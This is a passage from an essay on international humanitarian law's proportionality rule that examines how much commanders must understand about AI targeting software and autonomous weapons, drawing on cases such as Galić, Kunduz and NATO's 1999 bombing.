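# How Much Must Users Understand About AI Targeting Systems to Judge an Attack Proportionate?

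## What does the proportionality rule ask, and of whom?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how warring parties may fight. It permits some attacks that kill civilians. An army may bomb an ammunition store knowing that people in the next street could die, provided the attack meets several conditions. One of these is proportionality, which requires that the civilian harm the attackers expect not be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.

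Commanders have always made that comparison on partial information. Some now use AI software that proposes targets or estimates how many civilians a strike will harm, and some weapons select and strike targets on their own once a person activates them. States wrote the proportionality rule in the 1970s and did not specify in it how well the people who plan and approve an attack must understand such systems or the surroundings in which they use them. That has to be inferred from what the rule requires those people to judge.

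### The treaty text and the customary rule

The rule appears twice in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51(5)(b) classes disproportionate attacks as indiscriminate attacks, which the Protocol bans. An attack is disproportionate if the attackers can expect it to kill or injure civilians, damage civilian objects, or do some combination of these, to a degree "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) repeats the test in nearly the same words and requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that fails it. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent after the decision that the harm would be excessive.

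By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The United States and Israel are prominent in the debate over AI in targeting, so it matters that the rule is also customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and does not depend on whether a state has joined a treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, found that state practice establishes the rule in wars between states and in non-international conflicts, such as those between a government and an armed group. Their wording closely follows the Protocol's.

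Complaints that the rule is hard to apply date from its drafting. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck record that France voted against Article 51 at the drafting conference because it thought the complexity of the fifth paragraph would hamper a state defending itself against an invader. France later ratified without a reservation to the provision. Mexico thought the article so essential that no state should be able to make reservations to it. Several other delegations considered the proportionality principle a danger to civilians but had no alternative to offer.

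### Harm, advantage, and "excessive"

Incidental harm means death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, that results from an attack on a military target. The rule concerns the incidental harm that attackers can expect, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to promote and develop this body of law, interprets broadly. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) says that attackers must count all direct and indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, with no limit in time or distance, as long as the attack causes it. For example, a strike on an electricity substation might kill two technicians on the site and stop the pumps that supply a district with water. An attacker who can foresee the loss of water must count it along with the deaths. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026),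 an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, makes the same point about delayed damage to civilian infrastructure. The Protocol does not mention indirect effects, so including them is a matter of interpretation, though it is hard to see why a foreseeable death should not count as "expected" harm because it happens a week later.

The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which the ICRC reads as substantial and relatively close. This excludes speculative and hypothetical advantages. The advantage also varies with the state of the fighting. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal the night before an enemy column needs it and very little after the column has crossed. Even a system that recognises bridges perfectly would not show the commander whether the column has crossed.

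States and lawyers have long disagreed about how broadly to measure an attack's military advantage. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have taken the position that one must assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole" and not only that of its separate parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that are really linked, but insists that the whole be a finite event with defined limits. Its example is an air assault on an enemy's air-defence system in which loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, attack individual radars. The attacker may value each radar in light of the larger assault. If strikes are not linked in this way, the advantage from each one has to justify the incidental harm it causes. This matters for any weapon that may strike several times after a single activation, because its user could be tempted to weigh the total benefit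 of the operation against the harm of each individual strike.

The treaty sets no number for when expected civilian harm is "excessive" in relation to the military advantage. Five expected deaths may be excessive in an attack on a parked truck but not in one on a headquarters. *The principle of proportionality*, a legal guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, lists the rule among the hardest in IHL to apply because it requires balancing two things that have little to do with each other. Civilian lives and military progress have no common unit, so lawyers compare a real decision with the one a hypothetical reasonable commander would have made with the same information. This standard leaves some room for competent officers to disagree.

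### Estimating and weighing

This judgement involves two tasks. The first is to estimate facts: what the target is, who and what is near it, what the weapon will do, and what the enemy will lose. The second is to weigh values by deciding whether the estimated harm is too great for the estimated advantage.

When staff plan an attack at two in the morning on a fuel depot forty metres from an apartment block, better evidence can help them estimate how many people will be at home, whether the fuel will burn or explode, and whether the enemy has another depot within reach. Suppose they settle on four likely deaths and a three-day delay to an enemy offensive. Two officers can accept both figures and still disagree about whether four deaths are excessive for a three-day delay, and further surveillance of the depot won't settle that disagreement. They can also agree on what is excessive but reach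 opposite conclusions because one trusts the estimate of four deaths and the other thinks it could be forty.

An estimate of civilian harm usually covers a range of possible outcomes. One strike might be almost certain to kill two civilians, while another has a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of hitting a full shelter and killing twenty. The average is two deaths in both cases. The treaty refers to harm that "may be expected" but does not define this as a statistical average, and a commander might reasonably treat the two strikes differently, or order another look at the shelter first. If the software reports only "2" for each strike, the commander does not see the range of outcomes needed to judge proportionality.

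That example also shows why the tasks are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Somebody has to decide what an estimate will include, and that decision already involves value judgements. If a tool counts expected deaths but leaves out injuries and the loss of a water supply, those harms carry no weight in its output, even if the officer reading it would have considered them important. Thresholds can have a similar effect. The United States for some years used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher approval. It determined who could approve an attack and did not define what was lawful, but a number like that easily becomes the starting point for people's judgements. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, takes this concern furthest,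 arguing that over-reliance on computational models risks displacing the contextual, qualitative judgement that a lawful decision needs, and may make civilian harm seem normal.

The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision-support systems on legal assessments* (2023) reports the researcher Taylor Woodcock's conclusion that decision-support systems lacked the capacity for the contextual, value-based judgement that proportionality requires. That conclusion was about the systems of 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. A stronger argument against leaving the weighing to software is that Article 57 places the duty on the people who plan or decide on an attack. Even if a model's judgements of what is "excessive" matched those of experienced military lawyers, those people would still need some ground for adopting the model's judgements as their own.

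### A judgement made in advance, by people

"Expected" and "anticipated" refer to the future, so the test is what the attackers could foresee when they decided to attack, and the number of deaths afterwards does not determine whether the decision was lawful. An attack that kills nobody may have been unlawful if its planners expected many deaths for a trivial gain, while one that kills many people may have been lawful if nobody could have foreseen the deaths. For anyone relying on a machine, the test therefore depends heavily on what they knew about its likely behaviour before they acted on its output or switched it on.

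In its position paper, the ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks that contribute to this judgment, but says people must also determine whether that contribution is good enough. On this view, it is misleading to say that a weapon "decides" to strike, because a person decided to launch it.

An attack must also satisfy the principle of distinction before proportionality is considered. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the supposed depot is really a bakery, there is no military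 advantage to weigh against the deaths, so the question of whether they are excessive does not properly arise.

The next duty is to take precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least reduce incidental harm. Some summaries of the law use a different order. The ICRC's online casebook, for instance, puts the ban on excessive harm third and precautions last. But it makes sense for a planner to consider precautions before proportionality, because the harm that remains to be weighed depends on the weapon, angle and hour chosen. The two duties are also separate. Even if a daytime strike killed three office workers and this harm was not excessive given the target's value, the strike would still be unlawful if the attackers could feasibly have waited until the offices were empty.

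Armed forces spread this work over many people and often many days. The United States organises it in a six-phase joint targeting cycle, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) follows the same pattern. The phases show where the parts of a proportionality judgement come from, although they overlap and repeat, and the law does not refer to them.

| Phase | What happens | Bearing on proportionality |
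|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent | The commander sets out the purpose of the operation and the limits on it | Shapes what will count as a military advantage |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Staff research possible targets, check them against the law and the rules of engagement, and rank them | Supplies the case that the target is lawful and worth attacking |
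| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage | Produces the main estimate of incidental harm |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves targets and assigns forces | The natural place for the weighing |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Units prepare and carry out the attack | Last chance to notice a change and cancel or suspend |
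| 6. Combat assessment | Staff assess the results, including collateral damage | Can correct the next estimate |

Before a commander weighs an attack in phase 4, other people and their tools have already described the target and estimated the harm. The proportionality rule applies to both types of targeting in the U.S. Marine Corps manual: deliberate targeting, which looks days or weeks ahead, and dynamic targeting, which looks hours ahead and deals with targets found too late for the plan.

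### Two kinds of targeting system

"Targeting system" here covers any system that helps to select targets or selects them itself. The two kinds leave a person with different work.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, estimates or courses of action while a person decides whether to attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sort its functions into describing a situation, predicting what will happen and recommending what to do. They found such systems reportedly in use for compiling target lists, for example by flagging a person whose daily behaviour correlates with that of existing suspects. They also describe systems that track targets and assess damage after a strike. For estimating civilian harm, the ICRC blog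 article describes collateral damage software that combines data on urban density with the location of critical infrastructure. Together, these programs can supply most of the facts that a commander is supposed to weigh.

The person still has to accept, check or reject the output, and then do the weighing. As Blanchard and Bruun point out, a false output from such a system causes harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. That is a safeguard, but its strength depends on whether the person can notice that the output is false. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the speed that armed forces often want from these tools both weaken this safeguard.

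An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once activated. It strikes when its sensors register a match with a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings or data that the system treats as marking a target. A profile might combine the shape, heat signature and speed of a certain type of armoured vehicle. Such weapons don't require AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

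The person who activates such a weapon does not choose the particular object it will hit, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike. They therefore have to make the whole proportionality judgement earlier and in more general terms. For example, a munition might search a district for mobile radars for six hours. The radar that triggers it may be standing in an empty field, or it may have parked beside a clinic in the fifth hour. The ICRC concludes that the user must be satisfied, at activation, that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. It bases this on treating each strike as an attack that begins at activation, and concedes that views differ on what an "attack" is. The ICRC has also campaigned since 2021 for a new treaty on these weapons. A less strict reading would still not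 remove the main difficulty, because after activation the weapon needs no further human judgement before it strikes.

In current practice the problem is often mild. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against plainly military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. When a ship's gun destroys a missile over open sea, there is hardly any incidental harm to weigh. The ICRC (2026) has since warned of a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, such weapons may operate. Looser limits make the user's advance estimates harder.

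The same equipment can belong to either category depending on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. An organisation's practices can also blur the distinction. If operators approve recommendations as fast as they arrive, a decision-support system becomes close to an autonomous weapon, because the operators are only passing its selections along.

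For this reason, human approval alone may not show that anyone has judged an attack proportionate. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to let its language models be used in fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, accepted that this limit may have ethical value but objected to the implication that human authorisation is the central safeguard. An officer who approves a strike based on a list of names and a casualty estimate, without knowing how the software produced either, has formally made the decision that Article 57 requires. It is harder to say whether that officer has judged the attack proportionate.

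The same doubt arises for someone who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing what else in the area might match its target profile. Both people must estimate harm and advantage before weighing them, and part of each estimate depends on a machine and on assumptions about the place where it operates. What must they know about the system and the context of its use before the estimate is good enough to weigh?

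## How much must a commander find out before judging an attack?

The proportionality test depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected, and so on what information that commander is assumed to have. If this is only the information that reached the command post, an officer who knows nothing about a piece of targeting software can lawfully approve its proposals. But ignorance of the software may itself be a failure if the information also includes what the officer could have found out by asking.

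### What a "reasonably well-informed person" would know

Lawyers often quote a test from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a trial judgement of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court that tried crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years of the siege. Under the test, an attack was disproportionate if "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making sensible use of the available information, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties.

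The imagined person is reasonably well informed and is in the real attacker's position, with the same enemy, the same staff and the same few minutes to decide. This protects commanders from critics who have had a year to study the attack and a full set of satellite pictures. But the real attacker may have been less well informed than the imagined person. An officer who never asked who lived above a weapons store cannot argue that he expected no deaths because he had no information about residents. An officer who had the right report but didn't read it cannot argue this either.

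"Available" could mean information a commander already has or information the commander could obtain. The second reading fits the test better, because under the first a commander could lower the standard by staying ignorant, and the words "reasonably well-informed" would add very little.

In one incident in the ICTY case *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), two shells struck a crowd at a football tournament. According to a summary of the case, half the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found that the attack, when planned, could clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. They did not have to settle how much a commander must find out before judging an attack, because shelling a crowd of spectators would obviously kill civilians.

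Henderson and Reece (2021), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, complain that courts have given little critical explanation of the rule's key terms. They read the reasonable commander standard as "objective but qualified". It is objective because the decision has to be one that a reasonable commander could have reached, so a sincere belief is not enough. It is qualified because that commander has military training and experience, and works from the information reasonably available at the time. Henderson and Reece also point out that the phrase "reasonable commander" does not identify who owes the duty. Article 57 binds the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, whatever their rank, so a captain approving targets at a screen has to meet the same standard as a general.

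The phrase "reasonable military commander" appears in the ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, which a committee wrote in 2000 to advise on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would put the same relative values on military advantage and civilian injury. It suggested leaving those values to the reasonable military commander, but added that in many cases such commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

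That is an argument for giving commanders some latitude when they weigh harm against advantage, but a weaker one for giving them latitude about facts. Twenty years of service may well improve an officer's sense of what a bridge is worth, but the officer won't learn from it whether a program counts people in basements.

### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

The "Rendulic rule" against judging commanders with hindsight goes back to an earlier trial. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through northern Norway. His troops destroyed homes across the counties of Finnmark and Troms and forced out the inhabitants. He later said this was to hinder a Soviet advance, which never came. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in the Hostage case. The judges considered the situation as it had appeared to him at the time and held that he could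 "honestly conclude" that military necessity justified the destruction. The case concerned the destruction of property, but the rule now applies to proportionality too.

Honesty alone would be a very low standard, since careless people are often sincere. Nobuo Hayashi's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (Lieber Institute, 2023) summarises a collection of studies of the case. Hayashi quotes the tribunal's key sentence twice, once with "honestly" and once with "reasonably", but he states clearly that under modern law the error must be both honest and objectively reasonable. He writes that attackers who err because they failed to check the accuracy of their information are acting unreasonably and in bad faith. Bad faith seems too harsh a charge against a tired staff officer who skips a check, but it is enough here that the officer acted unreasonably.

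The judges who acquitted Rendulic applied the rule that bears his name poorly. According to the historians whose work the Lieber Institute article describes, Rendulic thought some destruction was necessary but not the devastation of the whole region. That plan came from Joseph Terboven, who ran the German occupation of Norway, and Hitler approved it in October 1944. By late November Rendulic could see that a Soviet invasion from the east was unlikely, although other threats remained. The judges largely accepted his own account of the danger and did not work out what he knew, or could reasonably have known, about each place at each time, as the modern standard requires.

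States have declared in their own statements of the law that commanders should not be judged with hindsight. When Germany ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that a decision must be judged on "all information available" to the person responsible at the relevant time. The United Kingdom's declaration refers to information "from all sources which is reasonably available" to commanders. Commanders welcome the protection these declarations give, but under the British wording they are also judged on information they could reasonably have obtained. An officer who watches one video feed while a colleague in the next tent holds a contradictory report has not used all the sources reasonably available.

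### The duty to look

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives and that "it is not prohibited by the provisions of this Protocol to attack ...". Since the Protocol prohibits disproportionate attacks, the natural reading is that attackers must also look for facts that bear on proportionality, such as how many people are in the building next door.

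A commander has to gather only as much information as is feasible. The British declaration defines "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Another hour of drone surveillance may be feasible if the target is a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, but it may not be if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire.

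The ICTY committee described the obligation as "high but not absolute". In its view, a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about possible targets, and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify them. Commanders and aircrew keep some discretion over which resources to use and how. Part of this duty therefore arises long before any particular attack. An officer with four minutes to decide can fairly say that there was no time to consult another source, but that excuse is much weaker for an armed force that had years before the war to check whether its sources were reliable.

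Henderson and Reece single out the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual because most other military manuals simply recite the proportionality rule. Under the manual, commanders are to decide in good faith on the information available to them at the time. A July 2023 revision added that commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption guides a commander who is unsure whether a target is lawful, but it does not directly help one who knows that a building is an enemy headquarters and has no idea who lives beside it.

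According to an analysis on the legal website Just Security, if commanders must do everything feasible to verify that an attack will be proportionate, then a commander who tries and fails to verify it should hold fire. On this view, commanders would have less reason to try hard if failing to verify left them free to attack.

The incentive argument is good, but "verify" cannot mean "make certain", or hardly any attack near civilians would be lawful. A more workable version would have commanders reduce serious doubts by every feasible means and count any remaining doubt as part of the expected harm. If nobody can find out whether the building next door is empty or holds thirty people, the commander should not assume it is empty.

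The committee's account of an attack near Djakovica, in Kosovo, on 14 April 1999 gives some idea of how much aircrews and commanders can get wrong without being criminally liable. NATO aircraft flying at 15,000 feet or higher bombed convoys that contained refugees, killing 70 to 75 civilians. NATO said the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye from that height. Nearly two hours passed between the first bomb and the order to suspend attacks until the target was verified. The committee thought the aircrews could have benefited from flying lower early on to look at the convoys, but it found that neither they nor their commanders had been reckless enough to face criminal charges.

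That finding is weaker support for NATO's precautions than it may appear. The committee was advising on whether to open criminal investigations, and carelessness alone would not have justified one. It worked only from documents and tended to assume that NATO's press statements were reliable. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms.

### The Kunduz air strike

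A German officer's decision in 2009 raised unusually clearly the question of how much checking is enough. On the night of 3 September, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan. The trucks got stuck on a sandbank in a river a few kilometres from the German base. Colonel Georg Klein, the base's commander, feared that the Taliban would use the trucks as bombs against the base.

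Klein had two main sources. Infrared video from aircraft showed the tankers and many people around them, but could not show who those people were. An Afghan informant told an intermediary by telephone that all of them were insurgents. Klein had the informant asked again several times, at least seven according to German prosecutors, and the answer did not change. The pilots proposed flying low over the trucks first as a show of force, but Klein refused. His air controller had obtained the aircraft by reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy, although no soldiers were near the sandbank.

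Shortly before two in the morning, the aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs. Many of the people around the tankers were villagers who had come to collect fuel. Estimates of the number killed vary widely. Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* states that the strike killed and injured around a hundred civilians.

Germany's Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal investigation in April 2010 because the German offence requires an attacker to be certain that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm, and Klein had been convinced that only insurgents were present. The prosecutors also considered the strike lawful under IHL, given what he knew. Abdul Hanan, an Afghan man who lost two sons in the strike, complained that the investigation had been inadequate, but the Federal Constitutional Court rejected his complaint in 2015.

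In a separate case, victims' relatives claimed damages from the German state. The Federal Court of Justice ruled against them in 2016, holding that the law on state liability did not cover armed operations abroad. It added that Klein had not breached his duty in any event, because he had exhausted the sources of information available when he gave the order and could not have recognised from them that civilians were there.

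Hanan also complained about the investigation to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and that its investigation had not violated the right to life. The court did not decide whether Klein had done enough to check for civilians, or whether the attack was proportionate.

The German ruling that the commander had exhausted his sources is open to question. Asking an informant seven times can show whether the situation has changed or whether the informant contradicts himself. It does much less to show whether he is lying or is too far away to tell a farmer from a fighter. If two independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred. But a single source that is wrong one time in ten, and repeats its mistakes when asked again, will still be wrong one time in ten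 after seven answers.

Klein could not settle the matter from the video either, because villagers and insurgents looked the same on it. A low pass might have given him evidence from people's reactions, and would probably have made many of them flee. But he would also have lost the element of surprise and perhaps the chance to hit the fighters. Reasonable officers could disagree about whether a low pass was feasible that night.

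Some of what Klein most needed to know was about the informant rather than the sandbank: whether he could see the trucks himself, how close he was, and whether his earlier reports had turned out to be true. Without these facts, Klein could not tell how far to rely on the informant's statement that there were no civilians.

### Is the system part of what a commander must find out?

Software that reports four civilians in a building is a source much like Klein's informant, and this is the main reason to treat facts about a targeting system as information that a commander must seek. Intelligence staffs in NATO countries already grade a human source for reliability and grade each report separately for credibility. It would be odd to require these checks for an informant on the telephone but not for a program that supplies a hundred targets a day.

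The NATO bombing report contains a closer parallel. On 7 May 1999 NATO aircraft hit the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about fifteen. The planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. They had its street address, but none of the three maps they consulted showed the building, so an intelligence officer estimated its position using land navigation techniques that give only an approximate location. The committee considered those techniques suitable for finding distant or inaccessible points but inappropriate for aerial targeting.

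Nobody who reviewed the target questioned the method. The reviewers checked the coordinates against databases, but none of these had the embassy in the right place, and part of the check was circular because it relied on information an analyst had already entered. Very late in the process, another intelligence officer suspected a mistake, but the concern did not reach the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

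To catch this error, the reviewers needed to know what the location technique was good for and how the databases got their contents. Further research into the procurement agency would not have exposed it. The facts they needed were about the targeting process and are similar to those one would want about a piece of AI software.

Courts have also treated a weapon's performance as relevant to what its user intended. In 1996, ICTY judges considered an attack on Zagreb with Orkan rockets carrying cluster warheads. According to the ICTY committee, the judges took the use of this inaccurate rocket, the absence of military targets nearby and the accused man's own statements as evidence of an intention to attack civilians. The same reasoning seems to apply to an attacker who chooses a system that often mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

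This case is strongest where the information is easy to get. An armed force can test a system before a war and write down the results in a form an officer can read in a few minutes. The standing duty to collect and evaluate information seems to cover this work, and once it is done, any single attack requires little extra time or effort.

A serious reply is that the reasonable commander standard forgives honest reliance on issued equipment. Artillery officers do not recalculate their firing tables, and pilots do not check the satellites that guide their bombs. An army could not fight if its officers had to investigate every tool before using it. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) describes the rule as covering commanders' good-faith decisions based on intelligence that later proves irrelevant, outdated or false. A decision based on false output from approved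 software would seem to fit this description.

The NATO bombing report also supports this side. Its committee assigned no responsibility to the aircrew who bombed the embassy, since others had given them the wrong target. The committee also considered it inappropriate to assign criminal responsibility to senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. It warned against judging precautions by a single incident, since a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. Henderson and Reece would exclude from the assessment any harm that is "a mere possibility", which could include harm from a well-tested machine malfunctioning on a given day.

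These points show that a commander may rely on others, but not that a commander may rely on a system without any grounds. The gunner's trust in the firing tables is reasonable because somebody fired the gun many times and recorded where the shells landed. The tables also list the conditions they apply to, and the gunner knows which shell and charge are in use. The argument about percentages likewise works only if somebody knows the percentage. A malfunction that nobody has reason to expect may be a mere possibility, but a commander should expect an error that testers found in one case out of twenty.

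When an army issues a system, that is some evidence that it works, but only for the uses in which somebody tested it. Testing software on concrete apartment blocks, for example, gives an officer little reason to believe its estimate of deaths in a village of mud-brick houses, even if the officer is honest and received the software through the proper channels. The officer who located the procurement agency made a similar mistake by using a sound technique for a job it did not suit.

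The committee's refusal to assign blame also does not show that anyone had adequate grounds to launch the attack, because people can be free of criminal responsibility even when nobody did. The United States accepted responsibility for the embassy bombing and, as the committee records, agreed to pay $28 million in compensation to China and $4.5 million to the families of the dead and wounded.

Developers and officers can also each rely on the other to catch errors. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, observes that people often treat errors in decision-support systems as non-critical because they presume human oversight will correct them. If developers tolerate a certain error rate because an officer will check each output, while the officer trusts the output because the developers have tested it, errors will get through even when both act in good faith. Commanders can leave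 much of the detailed knowledge to their staff and to testers, but they need some reason to think those people have it and have taken it into account.

The reply therefore spares a commander from investigating an issued system from scratch, but the commander still needs grounds for trusting it in the kind of attack at hand. The commander must also look further when something suggests that the system is failing, as the officer who doubted the embassy's location tried to do.

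How much a commander must find out about an AI targeting system depends on how heavily the judgement rests on it. Suppose software flags a farmhouse as a rocket store. If a patrol then watches fighters carry rockets inside and counts the people living nearby, studying the software would tell the commander very little more, because the judgement no longer depends much on its output. If the software supplies both the identification and the casualty estimate, and nobody has checked the farmhouse in any other way, the software's reliability is one of the most important facts in the case.

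Sometimes a commander cannot find out how reliable a system will be in a particular setting, perhaps because the manufacturer keeps the test results secret or because no one has tried the system in such a place. The commander's duty extends only to what is feasible, but the missing information still affects the judgement. With a decision-support system, the commander can often look for another source or choose a target that the staff can check. The user of an autonomous weapon has fewer ways to make up for the missing information once the weapon is active. If its reliability in that setting is unknown and civilians may be within its reach, the user has little basis for estimating the harm it will do.

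## Which facts about a targeting system change the judgement?

An officer who asks why a targeting system deserves trust could receive a thousand pages of technical documents, most of which would have no bearing on proportionality. One way to pick out the useful facts is to ask whether the officer would change their estimate of the harm or the advantage, or their belief that the target is lawful, if the fact were different. For example, the share of flagged people who turn out to be civilians matters a great deal, but the type of processor is irrelevant.

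Facts that change the judgement arise at every step between data collection and the approval of a strike. The officer who approves the strike often sees only the resulting name, address, score and expected number of deaths.

### From raw data to a nominated target

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides targeting into stages. People decide which class of persons or objects they may lawfully attack, choose a method for recognising members of that class, and choose the features to look for. The system and its operator then classify particular people or objects, and somebody has to find them. Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers all of these stages, because a failure at any of them can kill civilians. For example, lawyers might study a factory carefully and correctly conclude that it is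 a military objective, but the pilots could still attack the wrong building if they fly too high to tell it from a similar civilian factory.

Voss points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that proportionality assessments almost always rest on intelligence analysis, as does a commander's certainty about what a target is and what it is worth. The age of the data collected for that analysis can therefore matter more than anything the software later does with them.

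This may be what went wrong in Minab, Iran, where a strike hit a primary school on 28 February 2026. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. According to Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), a Russian-language article relaying a Bloomberg investigation, the dead included at least 123 children, and the Pentagon had used outdated data, satellite images and Maven, the US military's AI targeting software. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. But the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and AI's role in the strike remains unresolved (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog suggests that, if Maven was used, false data could have led it to classify the school as a military objective. It adds that journalists identified the building as civilian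 from open sources.

If old data caused the strike, a better classifier would not have prevented it, because even a flawless program would have nominated the same building from the outdated record. The approving officer needed to know the date of the record.

The next choice is which features mark a target. Sometimes a system can look for the feature that makes a person lawful to attack, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. More often it has to use a proxy, a feature that tends to accompany the legally relevant one. A uniform is a proxy, and in a war between regular armies it is so reliable that soldiers hardly think of it as one. When fighters dress like civilians, analysts have to combine many weak proxies.

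Wolf's main illustration is Lavender, an Israeli system that +972 Magazine described in April 2024. Israel's account differs from the magazine's, and Wolf does not assume that the magazine's is correct. According to the magazine, Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The signs of membership reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Families who flee bombing also change address often, and some lose their phones. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, gives the example of a system that links people to enemy fighters because they once went to the same school. An officer who knows which features a rating is based on can at least ask whether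 civilians in the area share them.

A machine-learning system usually finds its features by comparing examples that people have labelled, and those labels can also be proxies. Suppose analysts labelled everyone on an armed group's payroll a fighter, including the clerks. The system would learn to identify clerks as fighters. A test that used the same payroll as its answer key would count those identifications as correct, so the published accuracy would not reflect the mistake. Anyone told that a system is "90% accurate" therefore has to ask what it predicts with that accuracy.

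A system trained on correct labels from one place can misidentify people in another. In one of Wolf's examples, the fighters in the training data mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to a different one, so the system treats signs of ethnicity as signs of being a fighter. If an army uses the system where civilians belong to the same ethnic group as those fighters, it will probably flag many of the civilians. The training data may also lack some labels. An article on Just Security observes that aid organisations may use logos that differ from the emblems the Geneva Conventions protect, and that AI models have to interpret them all. If nobody labelled a charity's logo in the training data, the system may treat a lorry with that logo on its roof like any other lorry.

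The output is often a score. A score of 80 means an 80% chance that someone is a fighter only if somebody has checked, in a similar population, that about 80 of every 100 people with that score were fighters. Otherwise the score may only rank people from less to more suspicious, though people readily read it as a probability. Viveros Álvarez adds that advertised success rates can be deceptive because some systems keep learning from new data, which changes the rates.

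Somebody then sets the score above which a person goes on the list. In an example of Wolf's, 99% of the people who show every feature are real targets, but only half of all real targets show every feature. A commander who requires a full match will endanger few civilians but miss half of the real targets. Accepting a 90% match finds more of them but also flags more civilians. Setting the threshold therefore means deciding how many civilians to put at risk for each additional real target found, and the officer who approves a strike may have had no part in that decision.

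The law does not specify what the threshold should be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the common idea that a single level of certainty is "certain enough" for an attack, partly because armed forces do not work that way. This makes it more important to know who set a threshold and why. If the staff lowered it last week because the list was running short, the names added since deserve less trust, even though they look the same on the screen.

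An operator normally checks a nomination before the person becomes an approved target. The value of this check depends on how much new information it adds. Operators who review some of the same data may catch an obvious mistake, but they will catch more if they can use information that the system has not used. +972 reported that Lavender's operators made one such check, confirming that each target was male. This would remove women from the list, but it could not distinguish a male fighter from his male neighbour.

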